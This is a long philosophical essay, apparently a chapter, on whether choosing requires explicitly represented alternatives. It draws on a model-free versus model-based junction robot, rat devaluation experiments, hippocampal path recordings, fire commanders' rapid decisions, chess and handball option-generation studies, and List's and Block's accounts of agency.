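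Suppose the left corridor leads to a lobby, and a door in the lobby leads to the charger. The stored values of turning left and going through the door both start at 0, with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9. On the first trip, going through the door earns a reward of 10, so its value rises to 2, while the value of turning left stays at 0. On the second trip, turning left leads to a lobby where the best action is now worth 2, so the value of turning left rises to 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36. Over many trips, the value of the door approaches 10 and the value of the turn approaches 9. The turn gains value from the later reward, although the robot never stores the fact that the turn leads to the lobby.

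The planner is model-based. It stores what each action leads to separately from what each outcome is worth, and combines the two only when it has to choose. To do this, it weights the worth of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This is the expected-utility formula of Adlam and colleagues, with a discount for later outcomes. The planner uses what the charger is worth now, whereas stored values reflect what it was worth during training.

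Now suppose the charger breaks. To keep the sums simple, put it back at the end of the left corridor, with no lobby, and keep the learning rate at 0.2. Each trip to the left now earns 0, so each trip removes a fifth of the stored value:

10 → 8 → 6.4 → 5.12 → 4.10 → 3.28

After four useless trips, left is still worth 4.10, just above the 4 for the tool, so the robot goes left a fifth time before it turns right. Telling it about the fault in advance would not help, because it has no entry for the charger to update. The planner does have one, so once it is told about the fault, it compares 0 with 4 and turns right at once. It can also use uncertain news. If it is 50% sure that the charger is broken, left is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 and is still better. Above 60%, right is better.

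A higher learning rate would waste fewer trips. At 0.5, the values run 10, 5, 2.5, and the robot turns right after two failures. But at 0.7, a single failure caused by a loose plug would send it right. Another problem is that once the value-learning robot stops going left, its value for left stays at 3.28, so it won't detect that an engineer has repaired the charger unless it sometimes explores.

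Planning also has a drawback, because it takes more computation. Ten junctions with two possible turns at each give 1,024 possible routes, and a simple planner might check them all. The robot with stored values makes one comparison per junction.

The broken charger example is good evidence that an agent needs a model to choose well when things change. But the value-learning robot may still have been choosing, since its turns followed its stored values throughout.

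### Between a number and a map

An agent can also store something in between. In 1993 the neuroscientist Peter Dayan described the successor representation, which records, for each action, how often the agent can expect to visit each place afterwards. Later visits count for less. The agent keeps the worth of each place separately, and the value of an action is

$$Q(a) = \sum_s M(a, s)\, w(s),$$

where *M*(*a*, *s*) is the expected number of discounted visits to place *s* after action *a*, and *w*(*s*) is the worth of that place.

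In the version with the lobby, without the discount, the robot has stored that turning left leads to one visit to the lobby and one to the charger. The lobby is worth 0 and the charger 10, so turning left is worth 10. If someone tells the robot that the charger is broken, it sets the charger's value to 0, and the value of turning left also drops to 0. The robot then turns right at once, as the planner does.

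But suppose the charger works and someone has locked the door between it and the lobby. The robot has totals for the lobby and the charger but no record that the route to the charger runs through the lobby, so even if it is told about the door, its calculation for left still gives 10. It has to relearn its totals by travelling, and if each failed trip takes a fifth off the entry for the charger, it will again make five useless trips. A planner that stores each link of the route separately can delete the blocked link and recalculate.

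| What the robot stores | Told that the charger is broken | Told that the door is locked |
|---|---|---|
| A value for each action | Five useless trips | Five useless trips |
| Where each action eventually leads, and the worth of each place | Turns right at once | Five useless trips |
| Every link of the route, and the worth of each place | Turns right at once | Turns right at once |

These robots could have learned from the same trips, but they differ in how much of what they learned is ready for use. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees in these robots, as we would expect from Kirsh's account. Anyone who holds that choice requires explicit alternatives has to say how much about each alternative must be explicit. If the final outcome is enough, the robot with the successor representation meets the requirement, even though it never simulates a route step by step.

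### Models that nobody built in

An agent may contain the information a planner needs without having a planner's design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove this for agents that can pursue a wide range of multi-step goals. In their example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer, and it pursues whichever is more likely to succeed. An observer can work out how an agent's environment behaves by giving the agent many such either-or goals and recording what it does, without looking inside the agent.

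Suppose an agent can handle goals with up to *n* steps, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the true probability of some change in the environment is *P*, the estimate recovered from the agent's behaviour will be wrong by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For *P* = 0.5 and goals of up to 51 steps, the maximum error is 0.1 for a perfect agent and 0.2 for one that achieves only a quarter of the best possible success rate. So even a rather unreliable agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it can pursue long goals at all. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model had a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

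The result does not extend to agents whose goals concern only the immediate effect of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly without its behaviour giving any information about the probabilities.

Adlam and colleagues cite the theorem to support their account of agency, on which a deliberating agent runs a model for each action. The theorem supports this account only in part, because Richens and colleagues say they have shown that an agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The model is also implicit by Kirsh's criterion, because a user has to do a lot of work to extract it, with a special procedure and many questions. Researchers have to look inside trained networks to find out whether the networks plan with such models.

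### Agents without awareness

The philosopher Patrick Butlin holds that agency doesn't require planning. He compares DQN with AlexNet, a network that labels images. AlexNet learns from correct answers, and its label for one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. DQN's actions change the situation it faces next, and it learns to take actions that bring no immediate reward but give access to later ones. For Butlin, this instrumental behaviour makes a reinforcement learner (a system that learns from rewards) a minimal agent. A junction robot that has learned to turn left because of a charger beyond the lobby meets this standard without a model.

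Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* quotes a later paper in which Butlin argues that model-based learners act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals. For example, the planner represents the fact that going left leads to the charger, while the value-learning robot has only the number 10.

Leonard Dung, also a philosopher, thinks this is too generous. The brain predicts the results of possible arm movements using motor representations that the person can neither reflect on nor experience. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, these calculations might count as acting for reasons too. Dung thinks Butlin is describing goal-directed control, which is one part of agency. He profiles agents on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy (affecting the world without someone else's help), planning and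 intentionality. The junction planner would do well on goal-directedness. Dung proposes that the robot would score on intentionality if it had beliefs it could combine flexibly and could reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them.

None of the five dimensions presupposes conscious experience. Dung defends this by arguing that consciousness is hard to study, and that a concept of agency tied to it would be just as hard to apply. Separating the two also lets us use agency to explain things independently of consciousness. These are good reasons for adopting a definition, but they do not show that an unconscious system could score highly on all five dimensions, which Dung treats as an open empirical question. The case is much easier to make for a simple planner, because a few lines of code can carry out the model-based formula and hardly anyone would call that code conscious.

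Some writers go further and drop the requirement of planning. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) argue that model-free agents can have intent. They use a legal definition from the philosopher Antony Duff, under which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. They point out that this definition doesn't explicitly mention planning. But the belief condition is harder to meet than it looks. The value-learning robot keeps going left even when someone has told it that the charger is dead, so it is hard to credit it with any belief about the charger. It might still be choosing to go left without intending to reach the charger.

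The philosopher Nicholas Shea adds a condition that a planner could fail. *Representation and Agency* separates "outcome-directedness", which observers judge from behaviour alone, from "goal-directedness", which depends on a system's internal representations. Judging by the title of *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose* (2025), Shea wants accounts of goal-directedness to require some unity. If one planner in the robot steered towards the charger while another directed its arm to unplug the charger, each would follow the formula, but it is doubtful that the robot as a whole would be pursuing anything. A workspace could coordinate the two planners, but so could a simple rule about which one takes priority.

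### Rats and spoiled food

Researchers can test for goal-directed control by observing behavior. The standard method, according to Dung, is to make an outcome less valuable and see whether the agent adjusts. Adams and Dickinson (1981) did this with hungry rats in two experiments, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. The rats pressed a lever to earn one type of food and received another type regardless of what they did. In the first experiment they got the two foods on separate days, and in the second the foods alternated within each session. Adams and Dickinson then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had worked for and the control group an aversion to the free food.

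In the test that followed, pressing the lever produced nothing. Otherwise, a rat could have lowered a stored value for the lever after receiving the spoiled food, as the value-learning robot does after each failed trip. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the controls. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have linked the lever with its particular food, not just stored how rewarding pressing had been.

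The effect also appears when the same animal has two options. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats learned to press two levers, each for a different food. The experimenters then made one food less appealing by sating the rats on it, and offered both levers for five minutes without delivering any food. The rats pressed less on the lever for the devalued food, whether or not they had previously received cocaine (*F*(1, 27) = 26.33, *p* < 0.001).

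Rats don't always behave like planners. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes how, after long practice, actions can become habits that animals perform without holding the goal in memory. The same rat might therefore press a lever like the planner in its first week and like the value-learning robot later.

Even goal-directed rats differ from a planner that updates all its choices as soon as it receives new information. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar water. Eight rats received an injection that made them ill immediately after the session, and the other eight received it six hours later, a delay at which earlier work had found no devaluation.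 The next day, with no sugar available, the first group performed the second action in the sequence less than the other group did (*F*(1, 14) = 11.9), but performed the first action just as much. In a follow-up experiment, rats reduced the first action only if they had tasted the sugar again after the illness.

Balleine and Dickinson concluded that rats must taste a food and learn that it has become unpleasant before they will work less for it. The psychologist Robert Rescorla later found that rats worked less even without tasting it. Balleine and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to the action's position in the sequence leading to food, since making the food unpleasant directly affects the action nearest the food but not an earlier one. Prior experience also matters when rats become thirsty. According to *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward*,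 rats that had learned to work for a sugar solution while hungry worked harder for it when thirsty only if they had already drunk it while thirsty.

The experiments don't settle whether rats are conscious, so they don't establish that these rats plan without consciousness. A program that follows the model-based formula would also pass the devaluation test, so passing is not evidence of awareness. Butlin nevertheless takes Dickinson and Balleine's wider research as particularly good evidence that rats have conscious feelings, according to the abstract of *Affective Experience and Evidence for Animal Consciousness* (2020) on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work. If that is right, a feeling may help to set the value that the rat's planning uses. But the rat could have that feeling when it tastes the food and still be unaware of its alternatives when it later stands at the lever.

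### Possible paths in the hippocampus

Devaluation experiments show that rats use information about outcomes, but do not show whether rats consider one outcome after another. Recordings from the hippocampus, a brain area involved in memory and navigation, provide more direct evidence. Many hippocampal cells fire when the rat is in a particular place, so researchers can use the activity of a group of cells to estimate which place the brain is representing at a given moment.

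Adam Johnson and David Redish reported in 2007 that this represented place can move ahead of the animal. When rats paused at a decision point in a maze, the represented place moved down one path and then down the other. It was ahead of the rat more than behind it, so the activity was probably not a replay of the route the rat had just taken. Kay and colleagues reported in 2020 that the activity could switch between two upcoming paths about every 125 milliseconds, even while the rats were running.

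Each path seems to have its own recognisable pattern of activity, so this is some of the best evidence that an animal represents its alternatives explicitly, but it is weaker evidence that the rat compares them. A laboratory decoder can tell the paths apart, but the alternation helps the rat choose only if other parts of its brain evaluate each path and use the result. The alternation also occurs during ordinary running, which suggests that it may be a regular background process rather than a special act of deliberation.

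The timing is consistent with both the planning view and the workspace view, because cycles of 125 milliseconds fall within the range that Baars and colleagues give for a broadcast. To show that a rat was planning without a workspace, researchers would need to know how widely its brain shares the representation of each path, and they can't learn that from these recordings, which came from the hippocampus.

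### A fixed list of actions

All these robots start with a ready-made list of actions. The junction robot has two labels, L and R, and in Yudkowsky's planner the actions count as reachable before the search begins. A critic can object that comparing listed actions is the easy part of choosing. When the charger breaks, a resourceful person might look for a wall socket or call a technician, while the robot only compares two corridors and chooses the tool.

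The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a related difficulty in a comment on Yudkowsky's post. He wrote that our internal algorithms might never enumerate many of the possibilities open to us, so an account of "could" should refer to our internal state space instead. This seems to fit how people ordinarily speak. We say that someone could have called a technician even if the idea never occurred to them.

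One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much problem-solving can happen outside the list of alternatives. Someone has to cover at least one of three boards with dominoes, and each board has 24 squares to fill. A basic planner would try one placement after another. A person can instead colour the squares grey and yellow so that every domino must cover one of each. Only the third board has equal numbers of grey and yellow squares, so the first two are impossible to cover. The solver had to invent the colouring, and no amount of scoring placements would have produced it.

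This objection is serious against the claim that planning is enough for choosing well, but weaker against the claim that planning is enough for choosing at all. A diner who orders the fish because she prefers it to the other dishes has made a choice, even though the restaurant wrote the menu. A planner can also combine its basic actions into options that nobody listed for it. With two possible turns at each of ten junctions, it can construct 1,024 routes.

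A planner cannot get a new basic action, such as asking for help, by comparing the actions it already has, so something else has to supply it. In LIDA, proposers unconsciously bring possible actions into deliberation. In a trained network, an action may come from processing that never lists the alternatives.

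## The case for implicit choice

Defenders of implicit choice argue that agents choose mostly through processing that never lists the alternatives, and that they often choose well without comparing represented alternatives at all. Part of their case is about the nature of action and would apply to any agent. The rest comes from studies of human experts.

### A regress of decisions

If an action were a real choice only when the agent had first deliberated about it, no agent could ever start choosing. Deliberating is itself something agents do, usually for a reason. The junction robot, for example, might plan its turn because its battery is low and a mistake would waste power. For planning to be a real choice, the robot must first have deliberated about whether to plan, and before that about whether to deliberate about planning, and so on without end.

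The philosopher Gilbert Ryle made a regress of this kind famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle argued that if acting intelligently always required thinking first, the thinking would need earlier thinking to be intelligent too. Philip Pettit returned to the problem in 2010, and Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder applied it to acting for reasons in 2012. It doesn't help, Arpaly and Schroeder argue, to require only that the agent could have deliberated, because merely possible deliberation leads to similar trouble. They conclude that some processes must allow us to think and act for reasons although these processes are neither deliberate nor voluntary. Since we depend on them even when we deliberate, we should expect to find them everywhere. Deliberation then becomes a very useful tool for hard cases, and much acting for reasons goes on without it. (Arpaly's account of moral responsibility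 builds on a similar idea.)

One way to resist the regress is to deny that deciding is an action. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, discusses two philosophers drawn to this view. Galen Strawson describes most decisions as a rational kind of reflex, and Wayne Wu is open to the idea that a decision is just the automatic end of a longer activity. If they are right, a decision doesn't require an earlier decision. But Wu still thinks agents control their deliberation, so the regress can start again with deliberation.

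Shepherd believes that decisions are actions but finds it puzzling how anyone controls them. Before President Truman decided to drop the atomic bomb, he intended to decide what to do but did not yet intend to decide on the bomb. His intention therefore could not guide him to that outcome the way an intention to shoot guides a basketball player's throw. Shepherd's solution relies on attention and skill in deliberating. Nobody could deliberate about every use of that skill, so this defence of the view that decisions are actions also seems to need processes like those Arpaly and Schroeder describe.

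An agent has to stop deliberating as well as start, and if it deliberated about when to stop, it would have to decide when to end that deliberation too. LIDA avoids this regress with a timer.

The regress argument refutes the view that every choice comes from earlier deliberation, but not the view that every choice involves explicit alternatives. For example, a fixed rule could start the junction planner's search whenever the robot reaches a junction. The robot would not have deliberated about starting the search, but the search would still have a separate state for each corridor.

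### Reasons for one thing and against another

Explaining a choice may also seem to require alternatives. If the robot turned left because of the charger, we might think we have explained its turn only when we can also say why it didn't go right.

Bridges (2023), in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*, rejects this requirement. He wanted to thank a neighbour and baked a cake, knowing that a bottle of wine would have done just as well. His explanation is that a cake was a suitable way to say thank you and would not interfere with anything else he cared about, as it might have if he had promised his wife not to use up the flour. He calls an action that passes these two tests elementarily rational, and neither test involves an alternative.

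The argument depends on a difference between reasons for belief and reasons for action. Evidence that the neighbour is in Paris is also evidence that he isn't in London, since he can't be in both. But a reason to bake the cake isn't a reason against buying the wine, and is usually a reason for it, because either would serve the same purpose. The philosopher Joseph Raz also held that our reasons usually leave several options open, and inferred that something besides reasons must complete the explanation of what we do. Bridges replies that an explanation in terms of reasons is already complete, because it doesn't have to rule out the other options.

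The philosopher Colin McGinn takes the opposite view in *Action as Selection*. He argues that someone who chooses sushi for dinner wants sushi and not pizza or curry, and that rejecting the others is part of the desire itself. On his account, free action requires alternatives that the agent knows about, and reflexes don't count because the agent has not considered and rejected anything. If all desire works like this, every choice that comes from a desire involves represented alternatives.

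The description suits McGinn's example, in which the diner has just considered the possibilities. It is less convincing for a thirsty person who wants water without thinking of any other drink. Bridges has the better argument about what reasons do, but he knew about the wine in his example. It therefore shows that a reason can explain an action without ranking it above the alternatives, but not that someone can choose while representing no alternatives. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser would say that he only picked if he was indifferent between cake and wine, though he still chose if a choice just needs something that favours the selected alternative.

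Elementary rationality is also a modest standard. A junction robot sent for the tool meets it by turning right, provided its battery will last, even if it stores nothing about the left corridor. But if its real job is to collect as much reward as possible, turning right earns it 4 when turning left would have earned it 10. An agent can have a good reason for an action and still choose badly, so the claim that implicit choices are often good needs evidence about how well people choose.

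### Fluent action

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of early AI, thought that skill supplied this evidence. On his account, beginners follow rules, but experts respond directly to what a situation calls for, without consulting rules or representing a goal. He called this absorbed coping. He and his brother Stuart once asked the chess master Julio Kaplan to play at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The demonstration involved only one player, and the adding may not have occupied the processes that compare moves, so it is suggestive at best.

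The philosopher Peter Railton uses the term "fluent agency" for responding well to reasons without first judging that they are reasons. A storyteller who sees a listener frown may rephrase the next sentence without thinking that the frown is a reason to. Railton's idea is easier to accept than Dreyfus's because it doesn't require the absence of representations. The storyteller's brain may have prepared three wordings and let them compete, but the behaviour would look the same if it hadn't.

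### Commanders at a fire

The best-known study of expert choice outside the laboratory is *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988). It is based on interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a challenging incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then went back over it in order, asking what the officer had known at each point, what else the officer could have done and how the officer had settled on a course of action.

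The 32 incidents contained 156 decision points, moments when at least two courses of action were available. Officers often could not name a second option. The interviewers then asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes had to suggest an alternative themselves.

Klein and colleagues had guessed that the officers would compare only two options at a time, which they thought was a radical idea, but the officers generally did not compare even two. The table lists separately a week-long fire at an oil pumping station, a kind of fire the local firefighters had no experience of handling.

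| What the officers did | Pumping-station fire | All other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised a familiar kind of situation and did what usually works | 10 | 117 |
| Consciously compared options | 8 | 10 |
| Had to devise an option | 4 | 7 |

Officers compared options at 18 of the 156 points (under 12%), or about 7% excluding the pumping station. They rarely thought of themselves as having made a decision.

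From these interviews, Klein and colleagues built the recognition-primed decision model. An experienced commander recognises a fire as typical of a kind, such as a house fire with a common layout. The commander then knows what to expect and which actions are suitable, starting with the most typical. If the situation fits well, the commander takes the first action. If something seems wrong, the commander imagines carrying out the action, then adjusts it or moves on to the next.

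In one incident, an officer led his crew into a burning house and directed water at what seemed to be the seat of the fire. The water had less effect than it should have, and the room was becoming very hot and strangely quiet. The officer had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues think he had noticed a mismatch between the heat, the noise and the effect of the water, which normally go together. If so, this is a good example of implicit processing, since his order suited a danger he had not identified.

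The interviewers looked for comparison first and accepted another description only when they found none, so their method probably didn't bias the result against comparison. But some incidents had happened more than five years earlier, and nobody formally checked whether two people would classify the decisions the same way. Klein and colleagues also studied how commanders decide without assessing whether they decided correctly, and they offered their model as a hypothesis.

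A more basic limitation is that officers can report only what they were aware of. A commander's brain might compare three actions in a fraction of a second and make only the selected one conscious. Each of the three could have a distinct internal state, which would make them explicit by Steiner's criterion. LIDA makes one-cycle choices in much the same way, and a LIDA agent asked about those choices might give reports like the officers'. The study is therefore good evidence that experts often choose without conscious comparison, but it can't show whether they choose without any comparison. Experiments that control what people are aware of come closer to testing that.

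### First ideas in handball and chess

*Take The First* (Johnson and Raab, 2003) reports a study of whether handball players' first ideas are good ones. Players watched game scenes, named one or more things they would do, and then chose one. About 60% of the time, they chose the first option they had named. Players who named one or two options made more correct decisions than players who named five or six. Johnson and Raab proposed that skilled players follow a simple rule of taking the first option that comes to mind.

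An example with invented numbers shows how extra options could do harm. Suppose a player's ideas arrive in order of quality and are worth 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. The player keeps the first idea 60% of the time and otherwise switches at random to one of the others listed. A player who stops after two ideas gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2 on average. A player who lists all five gets 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.0, because the last four ideas are worth 3 on average. A player who compared accurately would always get 8, however long the list. The harm here comes from having good first ideas and being poor at comparing them with the rest. The handball result could also arise because confusing scenes both prompt more ideas and lead to more mistakes.

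Later studies in ball games mostly agree. In *The ecological rationality of children's option generation and decision making*, 97 children aged 6 to 13 watched soccer videos. They named 2.21 options on average and kept the first one 74% of the time. With less time, they named fewer options and chose better ones. In *When to blink and when to think*, a study of 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition chose faster and better than those who preferred to deliberate. This may partly reflect skill, since the experts were also the more intuitive players.

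*Elite Players Invest Additional Time for Making Better Embodied Choices* reports that when handball players responded with movements, the elite players chose better than the amateurs but took longer, contrary to what earlier work had suggested. They may have spent the extra time watching the play rather than comparing options. Still, the result counts against the idea that greater skill always means quicker choices.

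Chess allows a stricter test, because strong players and computers can judge how good each move is. Medvegy and colleagues (2022) asked 34 players for an immediate move, then for other promising moves, and finally for the best one. The players named about three moves per position. On average, the first move was better than the second, and the second was better than the third. Time pressure made most players choose worse moves but did not affect the strongest players.

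Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players who were weaker overall, using the same four positions, two that called for concrete tactics and two for long-term strategy. This time the first move had no clear advantage over later ones. Quick choices were no worse than considered ones, but players were especially likely to go wrong in tactical positions under time pressure. Raab and colleagues suggest that taking the first option works reliably only at higher levels of skill. That fits the arithmetic above, because the rule can't help a player whose ideas don't come in order of quality. Recommending implicit choice to an agent, human or artificial, therefore requires knowing how good its first ideas are.

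### What comes to mind

When a strong chess player's first idea is good, most of the selection has happened before the player compares any moves. A player typically has about 35 legal moves, and the players in the 2022 study considered about three. At 35 options per turn, two moves by each side can go in 35⁴ = 1,500,625 ways, which would take a person more than 17 days to check at one line a second.

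A computer can search 1.5 million lines quickly, but each further half-move multiplies the number by 35. Some trained networks play strong chess with no search at all. Chess also has rules that fix which moves are legal, while someone who has just missed a train has no such rules to define their options. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, use this example to point out that most experiments on decisions leave out the step of generating options, because the experimenter provides them. The stranded traveller could stand on their head or buy seven cans of tomatoes, but such ideas would rarely occur to them.

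If the traveller's mind found the ideas worth considering by comparing all the possibilities, it would have to represent them all, and there are far too many. If it compared only some of them, something must already have selected those. So at some point a process has to bring up candidates without first comparing them with everything it leaves out. This is the strongest argument for implicit processing in choice, because it doesn't depend on anyone's report and applies to machines as much as to people. It doesn't apply where the list is short and complete, as it is for the junction robot, whose options an engineer has already selected.

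Psychologists partly understand how this process works. Jonathan Phillips, Adam Morris and Fiery Cushman reviewed the research in 2019 and concluded that the actions people think of by default are both likely and generally valuable. One explanation is that people think of a few actions because of their stored values, then use planning to work out their value in the present situation. A cook might think of steak for dinner because guests have usually liked it, and only then remember that tonight's guest is a vegetarian. This would combine two of the junction robots, using stored values to generate options and planning to choose among them.

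The explanation also shows that "implicit" covers a range of cases. If the cook's mind stores a separate value for each dish, the dishes are explicit to some degree before any of them comes to mind, as the two directions are for the robot with stored values. The argument rules out a full comparison of every possibility and its consequences, but not a fast competition among the few dozen items that the word "dinner" activates.

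Kalis and colleagues use "option" to mean a mental representation of an action that is a candidate for a decision, which is narrower than the sense of an open course of action. The action need not be feasible, and the person need not be conscious of the representation. Kalis and colleagues also say that options usually come to mind already partly evaluated, before the person starts to compare them.

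*Options as mentalia*, a conference abstract from 2026, goes further and defines an option as a mental representation of a course of behaviour that the agent takes to be feasible. A painter wondering what to paint, for instance, isn't selecting from things already out in the world. The definition explains why people choose from short lists, since a mind can form only so many representations. It also allows for a second filter, perceived feasibility. Someone may imagine becoming a doctor but not see it as possible for a person like them, so it never becomes one of their options.

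If this definition is right, choosing always involves at least one represented option, and the purest form of implicit choice is impossible. But this conclusion depends on the definition, and an opponent can prefer Schwarz's, on which an option is open to agents whether or not they represent it. The definition also doesn't answer the argument from option generation, because something still has to produce the representations. And it requires only one represented option, which is all the officers had when they acted on the first thing that came to mind without comparing it to anything.

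### Simulation, training and false familiarity

Much of the fire commanders' thinking was explicit, as one rescue shows. A semi-conscious woman was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign below a highway overpass, held by two firefighters. The commander took less than a minute to decide how to secure her. He first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but he imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He rejected a second kind of strap for the same reason. He then looked for a different way of using the strap, but found nothing simple enough to talk his crew through. Finally he thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, which can be buckled from behind, and sent for it.

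The commander represented four alternatives and predicted the outcome of at least one. A defender of implicit choice has to concede that experts often represent the action they are considering in some detail, especially when the usual one doesn't fit. But the commander judged each alternative on its own, without comparing any two, and stopped at the first that seemed workable. A LIDA agent that acts on a single proposal once no objections remain doesn't compare alternatives either. So the commander's case supports requiring an agent to represent the action it takes more than it supports requiring it to represent the alternatives.

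The rescue also shows how a choice can go wrong before any evaluation begins. The belt was made for sturdy firefighters in thick coats, and the woman slipped through it and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. Ropes had gone out of fashion as rescue tools, and the commander realised only afterwards that he could have tied one to her wrists. He had considered four alternatives, and comparing them more carefully would not have led him to think of the rope.

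A critic can also object that the officers may have compared alternatives earlier, in training and in going over old mistakes, much as an engineer works out that left is better before installing a fixed rule. All the officers had at least 12 years' experience, and they had seen so many house fires that single cases had merged in memory. Defenders should accept that nobody chooses well implicitly without such a history. But the officer does not now represent the alternatives compared ten years ago. Nor did the earlier learning have to involve deliberation, since the robot with stored values improves by feedback alone. The critic's point matters to anyone who wants to build an agent that chooses well, but it does little to show that each choice must involve explicit alternatives.

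The more serious problem for implicit choice is that a situation can look familiar when it isn't. The robot with stored values keeps returning to a broken charger because the corridor looks the same as before. The officer in the house with the basement fire made a similar mistake at first when he treated the fire as an ordinary one on the ground floor. His sensitivity to signs that the fire was not behaving as expected saved the crew. If the signs had been fainter, or if he had seen fewer fires, the same quick recognition would have kept them inside. Implicit choice is safe only if the agent can also detect when its experience no longer applies, and defenders have to concede that the agent then often needs another way of choosing.

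The pumping-station fire shows that comparing options explicitly isn't always enough. A tank had ruptured, oil was burning in a wall of flame over 50 feet high, and the chiefs of six small-town fire companies had never seen anything like it. They argued over options for two days and achieved little, because they didn't know what each option would lead to. They then set aside a whole day to plan. Their most helpful decision was to call in consultants who had fought fires of that size and who saw at once what to do.

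## When a selection counts as the agent's own choice

The officer ordered his crew out of the burning house without knowing that the fire was in the basement. Most people would still call the order his decision and thank him for it, but they wouldn't thank a sprinkler for going off in time. Some philosophers think the difference lies in how we have to explain the officer's behavior, and they leave open what process inside him produced the order. Others think the inner process is part of what makes a choice the agent's own, but they disagree about whether it must involve awareness, commitments or represented alternatives.

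### Choice as the best explanation

The philosopher Christian List is in the first group. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, understands free will as the ordinary ability to choose one's actions and control them. A system has it if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: there are different courses of action it could take.
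- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

The last condition requires that the junction robot would not turn left if it did not intend to recharge, and that it would still turn left in other similar circumstances if it did intend to recharge.

List tests whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether we need to assume them to explain what it does. An intentional explanation assumes that the agent has several options, somehow evaluates them in light of its goals, and takes one of them on that basis. Political scientists explain votes this way, and economists explain purchases. List adds in a footnote that the evaluation can be anything from slow deliberation to something "fast and instinctive", so it need not be an explicit comparison. The fire officers would therefore pass the test, since we can explain what they did by assuming that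 they had alternatives, without assuming that they had a list of them in mind.

List takes this method from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that anything we can usefully predict by treating it as an agent is an agent by definition. List instead treats the success of such explanations as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive but is not what makes them able to drive.

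List argues that what is possible depends on the level of description, so a program can have alternatives even though its exact state fixes what it does next. Suppose the robot's circuits can reach the junction in one of four exact states. States *a* and *b* always lead to a left turn, and *c* and *d* always lead to a right turn. The description "battery half full, wants both the charge and the tool" fits *b* and *c* equally well. Both turns are therefore possible given the robot's beliefs and goals, although its exact state allows only one. List holds that the level of beliefs and goals is the one that matters for choice.

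On this account, any vague enough description of a system leaves several futures open, so List counts these as alternatives only where our best explanation of the system treats it as an agent. He holds that an agent can have alternatives even when its beliefs and goals already settle what it will do. List avoids alcohol and always orders a soft drink, as his friends can predict, but he insists that he could order wine. Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could "do no other" than stand by his criticism of the Church, could also have recanted, though only by abandoning his values.

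Under List's condition about explanation, explicit alternatives are neither enough for choice nor necessary for it. He considers a chess computer that examines every legal move and takes the one with the best score. A fixed rule that turns each position into the next describes this machine equally well, so he thinks crediting it with free will would be over-interpretation. The junction planner would fail the condition for the same reason, even though it has a separate state for each corridor. A large trained network with no such states might pass if it were too complex to explain without describing it as making choices.

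This makes choosing seem to depend on how clever the observers are. If engineers found a simple mechanical account of the network, would it have stopped choosing? List can reply that the discovery would change only our evidence. But then the chess computer's simplicity is a stronger reason to suspend judgement about whether it chooses than to deny that it does. List also notes that the mechanical description may still involve talk of choice, if we need the machine's scoring function to write down the rule.

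### A table with every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) uses an imagined machine to defend the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. The machine stores every possible one-hour typed conversation with a judge in which its own side reads like the words of an ordinary person. At each turn, it finds a stored conversation that begins as the present one has and types the next line. It can answer anything a judge might ask just by looking up lines, and most people feel that nothing going on inside it deserves credit for the answers.

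A junction robot built on this plan would store an action for every history it could meet. If each junction could look ten different ways, a trip past 20 junctions would need 10²⁰ entries. Nobody could build this robot, but the argument only requires that it be possible in principle. Adlam and colleagues objected to lookup tables because the tables fail in situations outside their entries. This table is stipulated to hold the right action for every situation. If the robot still isn't choosing, the reason must be something other than how well it selects.

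Giving the machine more explicit alternatives would not give it a basis for favouring one. Suppose the table holds three sensible replies for every point in the conversation and the machine draws one at random. It now has several alternatives in separate, usable form, but nothing in it favours the reply it takes, so on the narrower definition it is picking rather than choosing.

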